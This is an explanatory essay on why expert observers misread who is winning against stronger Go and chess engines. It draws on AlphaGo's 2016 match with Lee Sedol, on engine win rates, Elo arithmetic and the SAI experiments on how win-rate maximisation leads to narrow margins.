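# Why expert observers misjudge who is winning against stronger game engines

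## What it means to be winning, and how people and engines measure it

In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, faced Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in a five-game match in Seoul. Late in the first game Michael Redmond, a commentator and a professional of the highest rank, still thought the position was "very close". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was shaking his head, because the company's technical team could see AlphaGo's own estimate and knew that it was winning. Lee resigned soon afterwards. *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016) describes the scene from the room where Hassabis sat.

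An engine is a program that plays a board game and evaluates its positions. Today's engines are far stronger than any human at Go and chess. Experts watching them play can think a game is even, or prefer the losing side, until shortly before it ends. This is partly because the experts are less skilled than the engines, but also because "winning" covers several different quantities, and because of the units people and engines use to express them.

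### Points in Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, with Black going first. Stones never move, but a stone or connected string of stones is captured when enemy stones fill every empty point next to it, and the capturing player keeps it as a prisoner. The main aim is to surround empty space. Under the rules in the British Go Association's *How to Play*, each player scores one point at the end for every vacant point inside their own territory and one for every prisoner. In the guide's example, Black has surrounded 15 points and captured one stone, for a total of 16, while White has 17 points of territory and wins by one.

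Some players instead add up their living stones and the space around them, ignoring prisoners. The American Go Association's concise rules (1991) allow either method because both give the same difference between the players' scores. The player with the higher score wins, and a win by one point counts as much as a win by forty.

Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points, called komi, as compensation. The British Go Association estimates from experience that the first move is worth about 7 points, and notes that tournaments often set komi at 7.5. The half point prevents a draw, since nobody can score half a point on the board.

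Half-point komi also means that, leaving aside rare repetitions, every position, including the empty board, is already a win for one side if both sides play perfectly. The mathematics education site NRICH points out that the correct komi, the one that would make a perfectly played game a draw, has to be a whole number. If it is 7 and the tournament uses 7.5, White is half a point ahead before anyone has placed a stone. NRICH also notes that nobody knows how to play Go perfectly except on tiny boards of up to about 5 by 5. So when a commentator calls a Go position even, the claim has to be about fallible players or the commentator's own uncertainty.

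The score margin is the number of points by which one side leads or can expect to win. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) observe in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* that strong players also tend to value moves in points. Counting is exact only at the end of the game. In the middle, much of the territory is still unsettled, so a player who announces a five-point lead has estimated how that territory will be divided.

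### Pawns in chess

Chess has no running score, and being a queen ahead counts for nothing unless it leads to checkmate or resignation. Players still keep a rough count of material, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop about 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and adjust it for things like an exposed king or weak pawns. Engines adopted the pawn as their unit and divided it into hundredths, called centipawns. An evaluation of +150 centipawns (usually written +1.50) traditionally meant that White's advantages together were worth a pawn and a half.

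For a long time, engines scored positions with formulas that programmers had built by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the open-source engine Stockfish did this in 2016. Stockfish gave a weight to each feature, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and added up the weighted features.

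Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, and its evaluations depend much less on material, so its developers have redefined the unit. In the current documentation, +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.00 means that a draw is nearly certain and both sides are equally likely to win. The developers fitted this scale to games that Stockfish played against itself, with a minute per side and a little extra time for each move. Most games that aren't won from +1.00 are drawn, so when two copies of Stockfish play, the side with a "one-pawn advantage" scores about three quarters of a point on average, whether or not it is a pawn up.

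Centipawns are also hard to compare across programs and positions. According to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, the values are particular to each program, and Stockfish used to give strangely high ones to moderate advantages. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, writes that losing a given number of centipawns in a won position is generally very different from losing the same number in an equal one. Go scores are easier to interpret, because players estimate the same points that the rules count at the end.

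### How an engine arrives at its estimate

Most strong Go engines, and some strong chess engines, follow the design of AlphaGo and its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same algorithm. The design combines a neural network with a search.

The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities over the legal moves, the policy, which serves as a first guess at what is worth considering. The other is a single number *v* between −1 and +1, the value, which estimates the result of the game when a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Written out, *v* estimates the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A little algebra turns that into a more familiar quantity:

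(1 + *v*) / 2 = chance of winning + ½ × chance of drawing

The right-hand side is the expected score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point, as is usual in chess. Go with half-point komi has no draws, so the expected score is the chance of winning. The win rate is the expected score written as a percentage. A *v* of 0.6 corresponds to a win rate of 80%.

The search then checks the network's initial estimates by looking ahead. From the position on the board, it follows a line of moves, favouring those to which the network gave a high probability, those that have turned out well so far, and those it has seldom visited. When it reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that value to update the average for every move in the line. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times and then plays the move it has visited most. *Engineering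 Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains that this work is needed because a promising move may run into a strong reply, and a less obvious one may lead to a better position. When Silver and colleagues ran AlphaZero on chess, it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Stockfish used, and still uses, a different kind of search, which assumes the best reply to every move and discards most branches early.

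All the network's knowledge comes from training. AlphaGo, the 2016 program, began with 30 million positions from human expert games and then improved by playing itself, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains why learning mattered so much in Go: no one had managed to write down rules of thumb that worked. AlphaZero did without the human games. It began with random parameters and learned entirely by self-play, with the engine choosing the moves for both sides. After each game the training procedure adjusts the network so as to reduce

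(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

where *z* is the actual result, **π** is the distribution of moves that the search settled on, **p** is the network's own policy, and the last term keeps the parameters θ from growing too large. The first term pulls the value towards what really happened. The second pulls the first guess towards what the search found after looking ahead. A better network makes for a better search, which provides better targets for the next round.

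The network learned its win rates from the results of games the engine played against itself. An 80% win rate is therefore a forecast of how the game would go if the engine took over both sides. Ismail counts this among the common limitations of engine-based analysis, since the evaluation doesn't account for the human players. Win rate is also a poor direct measure of the score margin, which can be tiny even when the win rate is high.

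### Three meanings of winning

If both sides play perfectly from here on, every chess position has one fixed result: White wins, Black wins, or the game is a draw. Game theorists call this result the minimax value, and it involves no probabilities. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, use it to define a blunder as a move that makes the minimax value worse for the player who makes it. The definition is clear, but for most positions neither people nor engines can work out the value. The exceptions are endings with few pieces, for which programmers have built tablebases, complete tables of results computed backwards from finished games. At the time of that paper, tables for six pieces, including kings, were manageable, but those for seven took up more than a hundred terabytes.

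"White is winning" can also mean that White would score more than half if two equally strong players took over the position. An engine's win rate estimates this expected score at the engine's own level, and the score can change with the level of play. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, yet White does better than Black in practice. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) measured White's advantage when AlphaZero plays itself. White scored 51.8% over 10,000 games at one second per move and 50.8% over 1,000 games at one minute per move, so the same starting position gave White a smaller advantage when the play was better. White's score also fell with longer thinking under each of the nine altered versions of the rules they tested.

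Spectators usually want to know which of the two players at the board will win *this* game. That is a question about practical chances, which depend on facts that no one can read off the position. As the Stockfish developers remark in passing, a side with a negative evaluation may still win against a weak opponent.

The three differ in a well-known chess ending where one side has a king, a rook and a bishop and the other has a king and a rook. With only five pieces on the board, the tablebases cover it completely. By one estimate, less than 4% of the positions in which this ending begins in real games are forced wins. This example uses one of the ordinary, drawn positions.

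With perfect play the result is a draw despite the extra bishop. Two top engines will almost certainly draw, but two equally rated masters quite often will not, because the defence is long and unpleasant and a single slip can lose. Between such masters, the side with the bishop should expect well over half a point. Practical chances depend on the defender, and in the same position they can range from a near-certain win to no winning chances. The English grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly won this ending 27 times in 27 attempts, but he could expect a draw at best if an engine with a tablebase had the lone rook.

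Anderson and colleagues mention a less strict definition of a mistake that applies here. A player may have two moves that both keep the draw, one of which sets the opponent much harder problems. The moves have the same minimax value, but against a human, choosing the one that is easier for the opponent gives up real winning chances.

### Rating the players

Practical chances call for some measure of strength, and the standard one is the Elo rating, which a player earns through results against other rated players. Anderson and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale in chess: most amateurs fall between 1000 and 2000, players above 2500 or 2600 are among the world's best, and fewer than about five people at a time are above 2800. Only differences matter for prediction. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, then

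expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For players with equal ratings, *d* is 0 and the expected score is 1/2. For a 400-point gap, the exponent is −1, so the higher-rated player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A 200-point gap gives 0.76 and an 800-point gap gives 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

That 0.91 is for a game from an even start. In chess it is a score that counts a draw as half a win, so it could come from 91 wins in a hundred games or from 82 wins and 18 draws. In Go, without draws, it is the stronger player's chance of winning.

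Draws also make differences between top chess engines look small. The Stockfish developers describe a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing victory. The winner's score is 58.5%, which the formula turns into a gap of only about 60 points. The gap between engines and people is instead too large to measure easily. To place Stockfish on the human scale, a person would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins, which the developers consider almost impossible.

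The Elo formula doesn't include the position on the board, and a win rate doesn't include who is playing, so an observer, meaning anyone who judges a game without controlling either side, has to assess both. The observer must work out who stands better and by how much, and also estimate the players' abilities, in particular how much better one of them will handle whatever is still undecided.

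## What commentators said and what AlphaGo calculated in Seoul

The professionals who commentated on the match in Seoul judged the games without the win-rate estimates that DeepMind's technical team could see. Comparing the commentators' judgements with those estimates shows roughly how long they took to notice an advantage that was already in AlphaGo's estimates.

Each player had two hours, then three one-minute overtime periods, and komi was 7.5, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a blog the company updated after every game. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) lists two English broadcasts. Redmond commentated for DeepMind with Chris Garlock of the American Go Association. Kim Myungwan, who like Redmond held the top professional rank of 9 dan, commentated on that association's channel.

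In September 2016 DeepMind published commentaries on all five games. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, noted that they included AlphaGo's real-time assessments. The commentary on game 5 gives the win rate at six points in the game. For games 1 to 3, the comparison relies on what DeepMind's staff did during play and told people afterwards, which gives approximate times but no percentages.

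### Game 1

Lee played Black in the first game and resigned after 186 moves. About three hours in, Chouard saw Hassabis pass an iPhone around to Google executives, whose smiles suggested they were fairly sure of winning. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers, had already whispered to Chouard that it was "looking good". The public commentators couldn't tell who was ahead until just before Lee resigned, about three and a half hours into the game.

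A user of the code-sharing site GitHub, junkwhinger (2016), posted the thinking time for each move of the match. The times look reliable, since for game 3 they leave AlphaGo with 8 minutes and 32 seconds on its clock, one second more than Google reported. According to these times, game 1 reached the three-hour mark at about move 148. So the commentators were behind AlphaGo's estimate for at least about 35 moves, which took 20 to 30 minutes. The real delay was probably longer, since Chouard recorded when the phone went round, and the win rate may already have been high for some time.

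Lee and Park reported in the Korea Times article *AlphaGo defeats top-ranked Lee Se-dol in historic go match* that the game seemed to some observers to turn in Lee Se-dol's favour when AlphaGo made "some inexplicable mistakes", which commentators couldn't account for. By the end of the day, many people were asking whether they had been mistakes at all.

The reporters didn't identify the moves, but An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called AlphaGo's move 80 "slack", meaning it achieved too little. In *Four More Games*, Kierulf (2016), who writes the blog of the Go program SmartGo, wondered the same day whether AlphaGo was already winning and was just removing risks. By junkwhinger's times, move 80 came about an hour and a half into the game. If AlphaGo was already ahead then, the commentators took much longer to notice than Chouard's account implies. But Kierulf was guessing, and wanted to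 see AlphaGo's evaluation of the move.

One group of amateurs made a similar guess during play. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a Go forum thread, 1-dan amateur Joaz Banbeck wrote from a San Diego coffeehouse that White had started playing endgame moves. People there were speculating that "it thinks that it has won". Uberdude, a British 4-dan, replied that there was still plenty of fighting to go. Banbeck later posted, "Sigh...it was right."

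The coffeehouse group had tried to infer AlphaGo's evaluation from the kind of move it chose, without counting the board. The group posted its guess during the game, so hindsight can't explain it, but it may have been luck. Uberdude also argued in reply that the supposed endgame move was really a skilful attack on a corner. If so, the group was right about the result for the wrong reason.

Two days later, on the rest day, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that Lee had overreached with move 27, mostly recovered, and then failed to anticipate AlphaGo's invasion at move 102, about two hours into the game. Yet near the end of the game Redmond was still calling the position very close, so the turning points were evidently easier to name once the result was known.

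Later engine analysis suggests that the commentators misjudged most of the game, not just its last fifth. *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, from the online Go school Go Magic, reports that modern analysis rates the game as comfortable for White from very early on, with a small advantage that widened steadily after the first fight. Commentators at the time described the game as comfortable for Lee. Go Magic doesn't name the engine or give any figures, so it is hard to know how large the early advantage was.

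### Game 2

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, which lasted 211 moves. At the press conference, Lee said, "At no time did I feel that I was leading". Hassabis said AlphaGo had been confident from the midway point while the professionals couldn't tell who was ahead, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016).

The professionals disagreed about whether Lee had made mistakes, as well as about the score. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay drafted before game 3, cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, AlphaGo's most famous move of the match. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game, when AlphaGo "very subtly built up an advantage" as Lee played a few loose moves. But according to a poster in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread by emeraldemon, Kim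 was telling viewers at around move 150 that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting one fight at the top of the board.

Another 9-dan, Yoo Changhyuk, blamed the defeat on mistakes that Lee made in overtime. According to junkwhinger's times, Lee's two hours ran out at about move 146. If midway means halfway through the moves, AlphaGo's estimate had favoured it since about move 105, some forty moves earlier. The overtime mistakes may have ended Lee's chances of recovering, but by AlphaGo's evaluation he was already behind when he made them.

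Some of AlphaGo's moves added to the confusion. In notes written between the games, Irpan (2016) recorded that commentators found it strange that AlphaGo played moves that seemed to give up points.

Lee's statement that he never felt ahead is weak evidence that he saw what the commentators missed. He made it after losing, and he could have never felt ahead while thinking the game was even. The British Go Association reports that after game 3 Lee spoke of having missed chances in game 2. The two statements are compatible, since a player can be behind all game and still miss ways to catch up, but they give different impressions of how close the game was.

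Even the final margin is uncertain. The British Go Association's report on the whole match puts Lee more than 10 points behind when he resigned, but its report on the day, *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016), puts the difference at "a few points". Because Lee resigned, there is no official score.

The delay in game 2 is therefore hard to measure. From move 105 on, the players thought for about another hour and fifty minutes, and the commentators were still changing their minds for part of that time. Redmond evidently saw the lead before the end, but the interview gives no time for this.

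### Game 3

Observers seem to have judged game 3 more accurately. Lee, playing Black, built a large framework (a loosely enclosed area that may become territory) and invited AlphaGo into it so he could attack. AlphaGo defended accurately, and much of the framework disappeared. From then on, in the British Go Association's account, Lee was "always struggling". He started a large ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing the same point, but AlphaGo won that too, and Lee resigned after 176 moves.

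The accounts agree that AlphaGo's lead was visible well before the end, though none gives a move number. Go Magic describes dozens of moves of fighting in which no group died, after which AlphaGo had a clear lead in territory. *Part 10 review of game 5 AlphaGo*, a blog post from May 2016, attributes the loss to a fatal mistake early in Lee's opening. Both were written by people who knew the result, so neither proves that anyone saw the problem that early.

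We can't calculate a delay because there is no time at which AlphaGo's estimate became high. Commentators most likely judged this game better because Lee had staked it on an attack, and a failed attack is easy to see. Game 2 had no comparable event, because the advantage came from small gains in different parts of the board. Game 5 did have a dramatic event, but it misled people.

### Game 5

AlphaGo had already won the match, leading 3–1, when Lee asked to play Black in the last game. DeepMind's commentary, *Game 5* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016), is by Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, with analysis by the Chinese professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. It gives AlphaGo's win rate as 56% after move 26, partly because AlphaGo was playing White, which its data favoured.

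The trouble began with a fight around move 48. A group of AlphaGo's white stones was in danger, and its escape would have decided the game immediately. Live commentators had already found a continuation that caused Lee serious problems. Then AlphaGo played move 58, and Lee's reply killed the group.

AlphaGo seemed to be in serious trouble. Hassabis tweeted that it "made a bad mistake early in the game" by missing a known tesuji, or skilful local tactic, and was now trying to come back. According to the blog review, the player sacrifices two stones, and then another, to leave the enemy group short of empty neighbouring points. Hassabis added that the tactic appears often in professional games, so AlphaGo should have known it, but that Lee's follow-up was probably better than AlphaGo had expected. The technology site 9to5Google repeated the story, reporting that AlphaGo had spent much of the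 game trying to recover.

Redmond was calmer and valued the mistake at about 5 points, which wasn't fatal. Google's blog allowed that the move might have been creative.

Fan and colleagues found that the win rate had barely moved. The table shows the win rate alongside what observers thought at about the same time.

| Move | AlphaGo's win rate | Observers' view |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | Lee appears to have taken a lot of territory |
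| 58–59 | Almost unchanged | AlphaGo has made a serious mistake; Redmond puts it at about 5 points |
| 68 | Above 70% | Lee looks pleased with the position |
| 80 | 76% | Lee has just played safe, perhaps in the belief of being ahead |
| 90 | 84% | "Open and undecided" at move 91, by the count in *Part 10 review of game 5 AlphaGo* |
| 106 | 86% | Lee struggling but "a little ahead" after the invasion that follows, according to the British Go Association |
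| 144 | 92% | Lee's last move was too passive; the game still looks close |
| 183 | No figure | AlphaGo ahead by a few points at most, by the review's count |
| 280 | Lee resigns | Lee about 2.5 points behind |

One of two explanations for the flat win rate at move 58 is that AlphaGo got something in return for the dead stones. Its next move, at the bottom of the board, would have failed earlier, but now Lee's best answer would have revived those stones. By move 68 AlphaGo had a large profit there and a strong wall facing the centre.

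The other, less flattering explanation is that AlphaGo's search never found the escape. A win rate falls when a position turns out worse than the search expected. If the search had not expected to save the group, AlphaGo's estimate before move 58 would already have been too low, and giving up the group would not have reduced it. Fan and colleagues concede that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game there, and they call the move foolish by the human standard of looking for the best one. The commentators may well have been right that it was a mistake, but if AlphaGo's figures are sound, they were wrong to think that AlphaGo was now behind.

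Fan and colleagues think that Lee made the same error and lost ground as a result. At move 79 Lee had to choose between running into the centre with a weak group and making the group safe at once. In their view he would have run nine times out of ten, but held back this time because he felt he was ahead after the capture. In AlphaGo's analysis, running was the better choice and would have left the outcome uncertain. After Lee played safe, AlphaGo turned the centre and left into territory, and the win rate rose from 76% to 84% in ten moves. The explanation relies partly on Fan's reading of Lee's face and sighs, in a commentary that appeared six months later, but it fits the way the game went.

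The blog review shows how a careful observer could still think the game was open. After move 91, the reviewer counted about 70 points of secure territory for Lee and about 30 for AlphaGo, plus 7.5 points of komi. The reviewer estimated that AlphaGo needed at least 35 more points from the lower left, couldn't tell whether it would get them, and called the game undecided. AlphaGo's calculated win rate one move earlier was 84%, but DeepMind didn't publish that figure until September, so the reviewer couldn't have seen it.

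The commentators and AlphaGo differed in how they valued the unsettled areas. Counting secure territory gives Lee full credit for the corners but leaves the value of AlphaGo's outside strength uncertain. AlphaGo's network had learned from millions of finished games what such strength usually turns into. Redmond described a similar pattern in game 2, where Lee took territory early and AlphaGo took the initiative. In games like these, an observer who counts existing territory will tend to recognize late who is winning, because the deciding points are made later.

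Commentators were better at judging single moves. Many thought Lee's move 143 was too passive and recommended an alternative. AlphaGo's analysis matched their judgement but showed White winning either way. Some had criticised Lee's move 69 for going too deep into AlphaGo's area, but AlphaGo would have played the same move. Still, most of the evidence of human error in this game concerns who was ahead, rather than which move was best.

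### How late the observers were

How long commentators misjudged game 5 depends on which move the count starts from. At move 68 AlphaGo's win rate was a little above 70%, which left Lee almost a 30% chance, so calling the game open wasn't badly wrong. By move 90 the win rate was 84%, which in the Elo formula is the expected score of a player rated almost 290 points above the opponent. A 92% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 420 points.

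The end point is just as uncertain. Fan and colleagues write that move 180 ended the last major exchange with Lee a few points behind, and that Lee must have recognised by then that the game was lost. The blog review's count at move 183 also puts AlphaGo slightly ahead. Measured from the 84% mark to move 180, the delay was 90 moves, or about two hours of play. If it is measured from the 92% mark instead, the delay falls to 36 moves, or about forty minutes. According to Google, commentators went back and forth about who was leading until the very end, so both figures are too low for some of them.

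The delay covered at least the last fifth of the moves in game 1 and possibly up to half of the moves in game 2. These are rough estimates from an eyewitness, a press conference and a stranger's record of the clocks. They rule out a delay of only a few moves, but they don't support an average.

Some of the apparent error also comes from the word "close". After game 5 Redmond called it "a close game throughout", which is a fair description of the score if Lee was 2.5 points behind when he resigned. But only half-point moves were left, so Lee could not have made up 2.5 points, and a listener who took "close" to mean that either player might win would have been misled. This ambiguity doesn't explain the commentary that put Lee ahead, which came from the British Go Association in the middle of game 5 and from the experts that *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites on game 2. For most of the match,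 though, the record shows that experts couldn't tell who was winning, which is a less serious error than thinking the loser was ahead.

Broadcasters and organisers also have reasons to describe a game as close, since this keeps people watching and is courteous to the loser. Google, which owned the winning program, described game 1 as "neck-and-neck" throughout, although its executives had been smiling at Hassabis's phone half an hour before the end. Professionals speaking in Korea about a national hero may have been slow to announce that Lee was losing. We can't know how much of the commentary was tact, but tact can't explain why DeepMind's own people became nervous.

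Most of the observers' statements also date from after the games, when hindsight normally leads experts to remember having seen the result coming. Claims to have foreseen it are therefore less credible than Redmond's admission after game 5 that it was difficult to say when AlphaGo had been ahead or behind.

AlphaGo's 84% estimate may also have been inaccurate. It was a forecast based on self-play and didn't account for Lee being the weaker player, so AlphaGo's practical chances were probably better than 84%. But AlphaGo could also have misjudged the position. By Google's account, it also stood well for the first half of game 4, which it lost. One win is very little evidence of whether 84% was accurate, and four games against one opponent aren't much more.

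*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* asked at the time who, other than AlphaGo, could check the human commentators. Stronger engines can now do so. Go Magic reports that their evaluations of game 1 support AlphaGo's evaluation over the commentators'. For game 2, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) used the later engine KataGo, which would have made one exchange before playing AlphaGo's move 37. This supports AlphaGo's choice of move but doesn't show who was ahead.

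In March 2016 AlphaGo's makers had no such check on its estimate of its own chances, and they didn't simply trust it. Hassabis said after game 2 that the team "weren't that confident" towards the end, because the professionals kept changing their minds about who was winning, even as AlphaGo's estimate kept rising. After game 5 he attributed the claim that AlphaGo had made an early mistake to the commentators. DeepMind later published AlphaGo's win rates for that game, and none is below 56%.

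## Why an engine that maximises its chance of winning shows only a small lead

Several of the moves that puzzled commentators in Seoul gave away points that AlphaGo could apparently have kept. Go players call a move slack if it gives up points without lowering the mover's chance of winning much, or at all. When an engine is ahead and plays slack moves, anyone counting points sees a small or shrinking lead, while the engine's win rate stays the same or even rises. The engine plays this way because of what its training rewards.

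### A reward with no points in it

*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes Go as having a single reward, which comes at the end and is either a win or a loss. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a win by half a point earns 1, and so does a win by 50 points. (AlphaZero uses +1 and −1, which works the same way.) A move that leads to a win in nine games out of ten has an average reward of 0.9, which is its chance of winning, regardless of the margin.

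During the match, fans explained the odd moves by saying that AlphaGo would rather win by 1 point 90% of the time than by 10 points 80% of the time. Irpan objected that even this gives the points too large a role. AlphaGo compares only the two probabilities. Points matter indirectly, because a bigger lead usually makes a win more likely and the network's estimates reflect that.

In a position where nearly every move wins, one move may lead to a 12-point win and another to a 3-point win, while the search gives both a win rate of 99.9%. The win rate then gives the engine no basis for choosing between them. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, notes that when all the values are equal, this kind of search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the policy network's probabilities. The engine therefore tends to play the move that the policy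 network rated highest before the search began. The network learned those probabilities from earlier searches, which gave no extra value to larger wins either. AlphaZero's network also had fewer such positions to learn from, because AlphaZero resigned hopeless games during training.

### From a lead in points to a chance of winning

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, proposed a simple formula connecting the two quantities. SAI, short for Sensible Artificial Intelligence, is a modified version of Leela Zero, which is in turn an open-source re-creation of AlphaGo Zero. In the formula,

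win rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−β*L*))

*L* is the player's expected lead, including komi, and β is the certainty about that lead. If *L* is 0, the win rate is 50% whatever β is. If *L* is positive, a larger β brings the win rate closer to 100%. The paper estimates that sensible values of β on a full-sized board range from about 0.01, for very weak players at the start of a game, to about 10, when the board is settled and one point decides the result.

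The table uses two invented values of β, a low one for an early position and a high one for a late position.

| Expected lead *L* | Win rate at β = 0.2 (early) | Win rate at β = 2.2 (late) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.5% | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 1.5 | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 73.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 15 | 95.3% | Over 99.9% |

Going from half a point behind to half a point ahead raises the chance of winning by about 5 percentage points early in the game and about 50 late in the game. The values of β are made up, but the results match the figures Egri-Nagy and Törmänen give for the effect of a one-point mistake, which are perhaps 5% early and 50% late.

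The formula also shows how a player's chance of winning can fall while the score stays the same. Suppose one side leads by exactly one point throughout the game and neither player makes a mistake. The leader's win rate is 55% at β = 0.2 and 90% at β = 2.2. A person counting points would notice no change, but the lead has become harder to overturn because fewer places remain where the opponent could win the point back.

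An extra point raises the win rate by roughly β × *W* × (1 − *W*), where *W* is the current win rate as a fraction. For a given β, this gain is largest when the win rate is 50%. At 98% it is about a thirteenth as large, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as the win rate rises. Machine-learning researchers call a similar problem the vanishing gradient, in which a curve becomes so flat that its slope can no longer be used to tell which way is up.

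The win-rate curve is this flat only when the lead is large, which is why engines that give up points still win. At β = 2.2, a drop in the lead from five points to three lowers the win rate by about 0.13 percentage points, which is less than the error in most searches. A drop from three points to one lowers it by almost ten percentage points, which the search will easily detect. An engine can therefore give up the first two points but will rarely give up the next two, and the game ends with a small margin that was never in much danger.

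Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe positions in which a player will probably lose by a little but has a small chance of capturing a large group. That player is ahead on average score even though their win rate is below 50%. SAI's formula can't represent this, since a positive *L* always gives a win rate above 50%. It is safer to read *L* as the number of points one would have to take from a player to make the game even. This is often close to the average score but needn't equal it.

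### Giving up points for certainty

Indifference explains why an engine might fail to collect points. It doesn't explain why one would go out of its way to give them up, and for that β has to change from move to move. Suppose an engine has two continuations to choose from, again with invented numbers. The safe one settles the last unclear group and leaves a lead of 1.5 points at β = 3. The greedy one keeps the fight going, for an expected lead of 8.5 points at β = 0.4. The win rates are

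safe: 1 / (1 + exp(−4.5)) = 98.9%

greedy: 1 / (1 + exp(−3.4)) = 96.8%

The engine takes the safe line, giving up seven points to raise its chance of winning by two percentage points. That is a clear improvement by the measure it maximises. To an observer counting points, the move looks like a seven-point mistake by the side that was ahead, and the game now looks close.

Irpan called this consolidation and thought it the more likely explanation when an engine that goes on to win gives up points in the endgame. Irpan also suggested why people find this hard to accept. If a player's count may be off by two points in either direction, a one-point lead isn't safe, and it is sensible to collect more points to leave room for error. In the formula, the same position has a lower β for a human than for an engine. If a professional's β is 0.8 for the safe line and 0.25 for the greedy line, the win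 rates are 77% and 89%, and the greedy line is correct. So a commentator who criticises an engine's safe move may still be giving good advice to human players.

Irpan wrote that engines have an exact measure of their own uncertainty. This was too generous, because three days later AlphaGo lost game 4 after estimating that it had a high chance of winning. An engine acts on its estimate whether or not the estimate is right.

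According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, play loosens at a win rate of roughly 98%. They were looking for ways to detect secret engine use in online games, and one sign is a player who is nearly perfect until the game is won and then relaxes. In one of their examples, almost all of White's moves matched the engine's best until move 86, when White's win rate reached 98%. After that the moves fell further short of the best available score, while the win rate stayed the same. White was probably using an engine, but nobody confessed. The 98% is only an observed figure. Nothing in the design of these engines switches at that number, and the formula implies a gradual loosening that depends on β and on how precisely the search can distinguish between moves.

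Loose play does not reliably show that an engine is winning, although the amateurs in the San Diego coffeehouse inferred this during game 1. After game 2, Irpan also advised opponents to be afraid when an engine starts to play loosely. By game 5, having watched people read an evaluation into every move, Irpan was more careful and wrote that there was some correlation but that it was "definitely not that clear cut". One reason is that the curve is flat at both ends. An engine's moves are as hard to tell apart by estimated win rate when it is at 1% as when it is at 99%, so loose play suggests an extreme estimate without showing which side it favours.

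### Tests on a small board

Go players knew about AlphaGo's narrow wins from its published games, but those games can't show whether the reward or something else, such as strong opponents, caused the small margins. In *SAI*, a follow-up to an earlier paper with the same short title, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) tested this on a 9 by 9 board, where training takes much less computing power.

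In July 2019 the team compared Leela Zero, which maximises win rate, with a version of SAI set to aim for points. Both played White against the same weaker network, which the team judged better than a strong amateur but below professional level. Leela Zero won all 200 of its games and SAI won 194 of 200. The team drew 20 wins at random from each, shuffled the 40 games and removed the names. Two amateurs, ranked 4 dan and 3 dan, then separately estimated each final score and noted whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves.

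On average, the two judges estimated that Leela Zero had won by 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. They found no suboptimal moves in 11 of Leela Zero's 20 wins (55%) and in 18 of SAI's (90%). The judges' scores differed by only about a point and a half on average, and excluding the games that either judge found hard to score gave almost the same margins, 6.0 points for Leela Zero and 15.0 for SAI.

So the engine with the perfect record looked like the sloppier player. But Leela Zero and SAI are different networks with different training, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the contrast is due to their different goals.

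Another of the team's experiments isolates the effect of the search's goal, because it kept the networks fixed and changed only that goal. When the modified search is ahead, it evaluates positions as though the player had to give back some points. The mild setting averages the win rate over penalties from zero up to the one that would bring the current win rate halfway down to 50%. An engine at 97%, for example, averages over penalties up to the one that would leave it at 73.5%. Over much of that range, each point changes the win rate more, so moves that differ in points have different values again. A stronger setting leaves out the small penalties and continues up to the one that would make the game even.

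Three strong SAI networks played with each setting in sets of 400 games, against the weaker network and against unmodified copies of themselves. The table gives their average results as White, with the modified goal active only when the win rate was above 50%.

| Goal of the search | Wins against the weaker network | Average winning margin | Wins against an equal | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
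| Win rate only | 97.2% | 7.5 | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| Mild push for points | 97.7% | 17.7 | 64.2% | 17.4 |
| Strong push for points | 90.7% | 36.2 | 52.5% | 22.2 |

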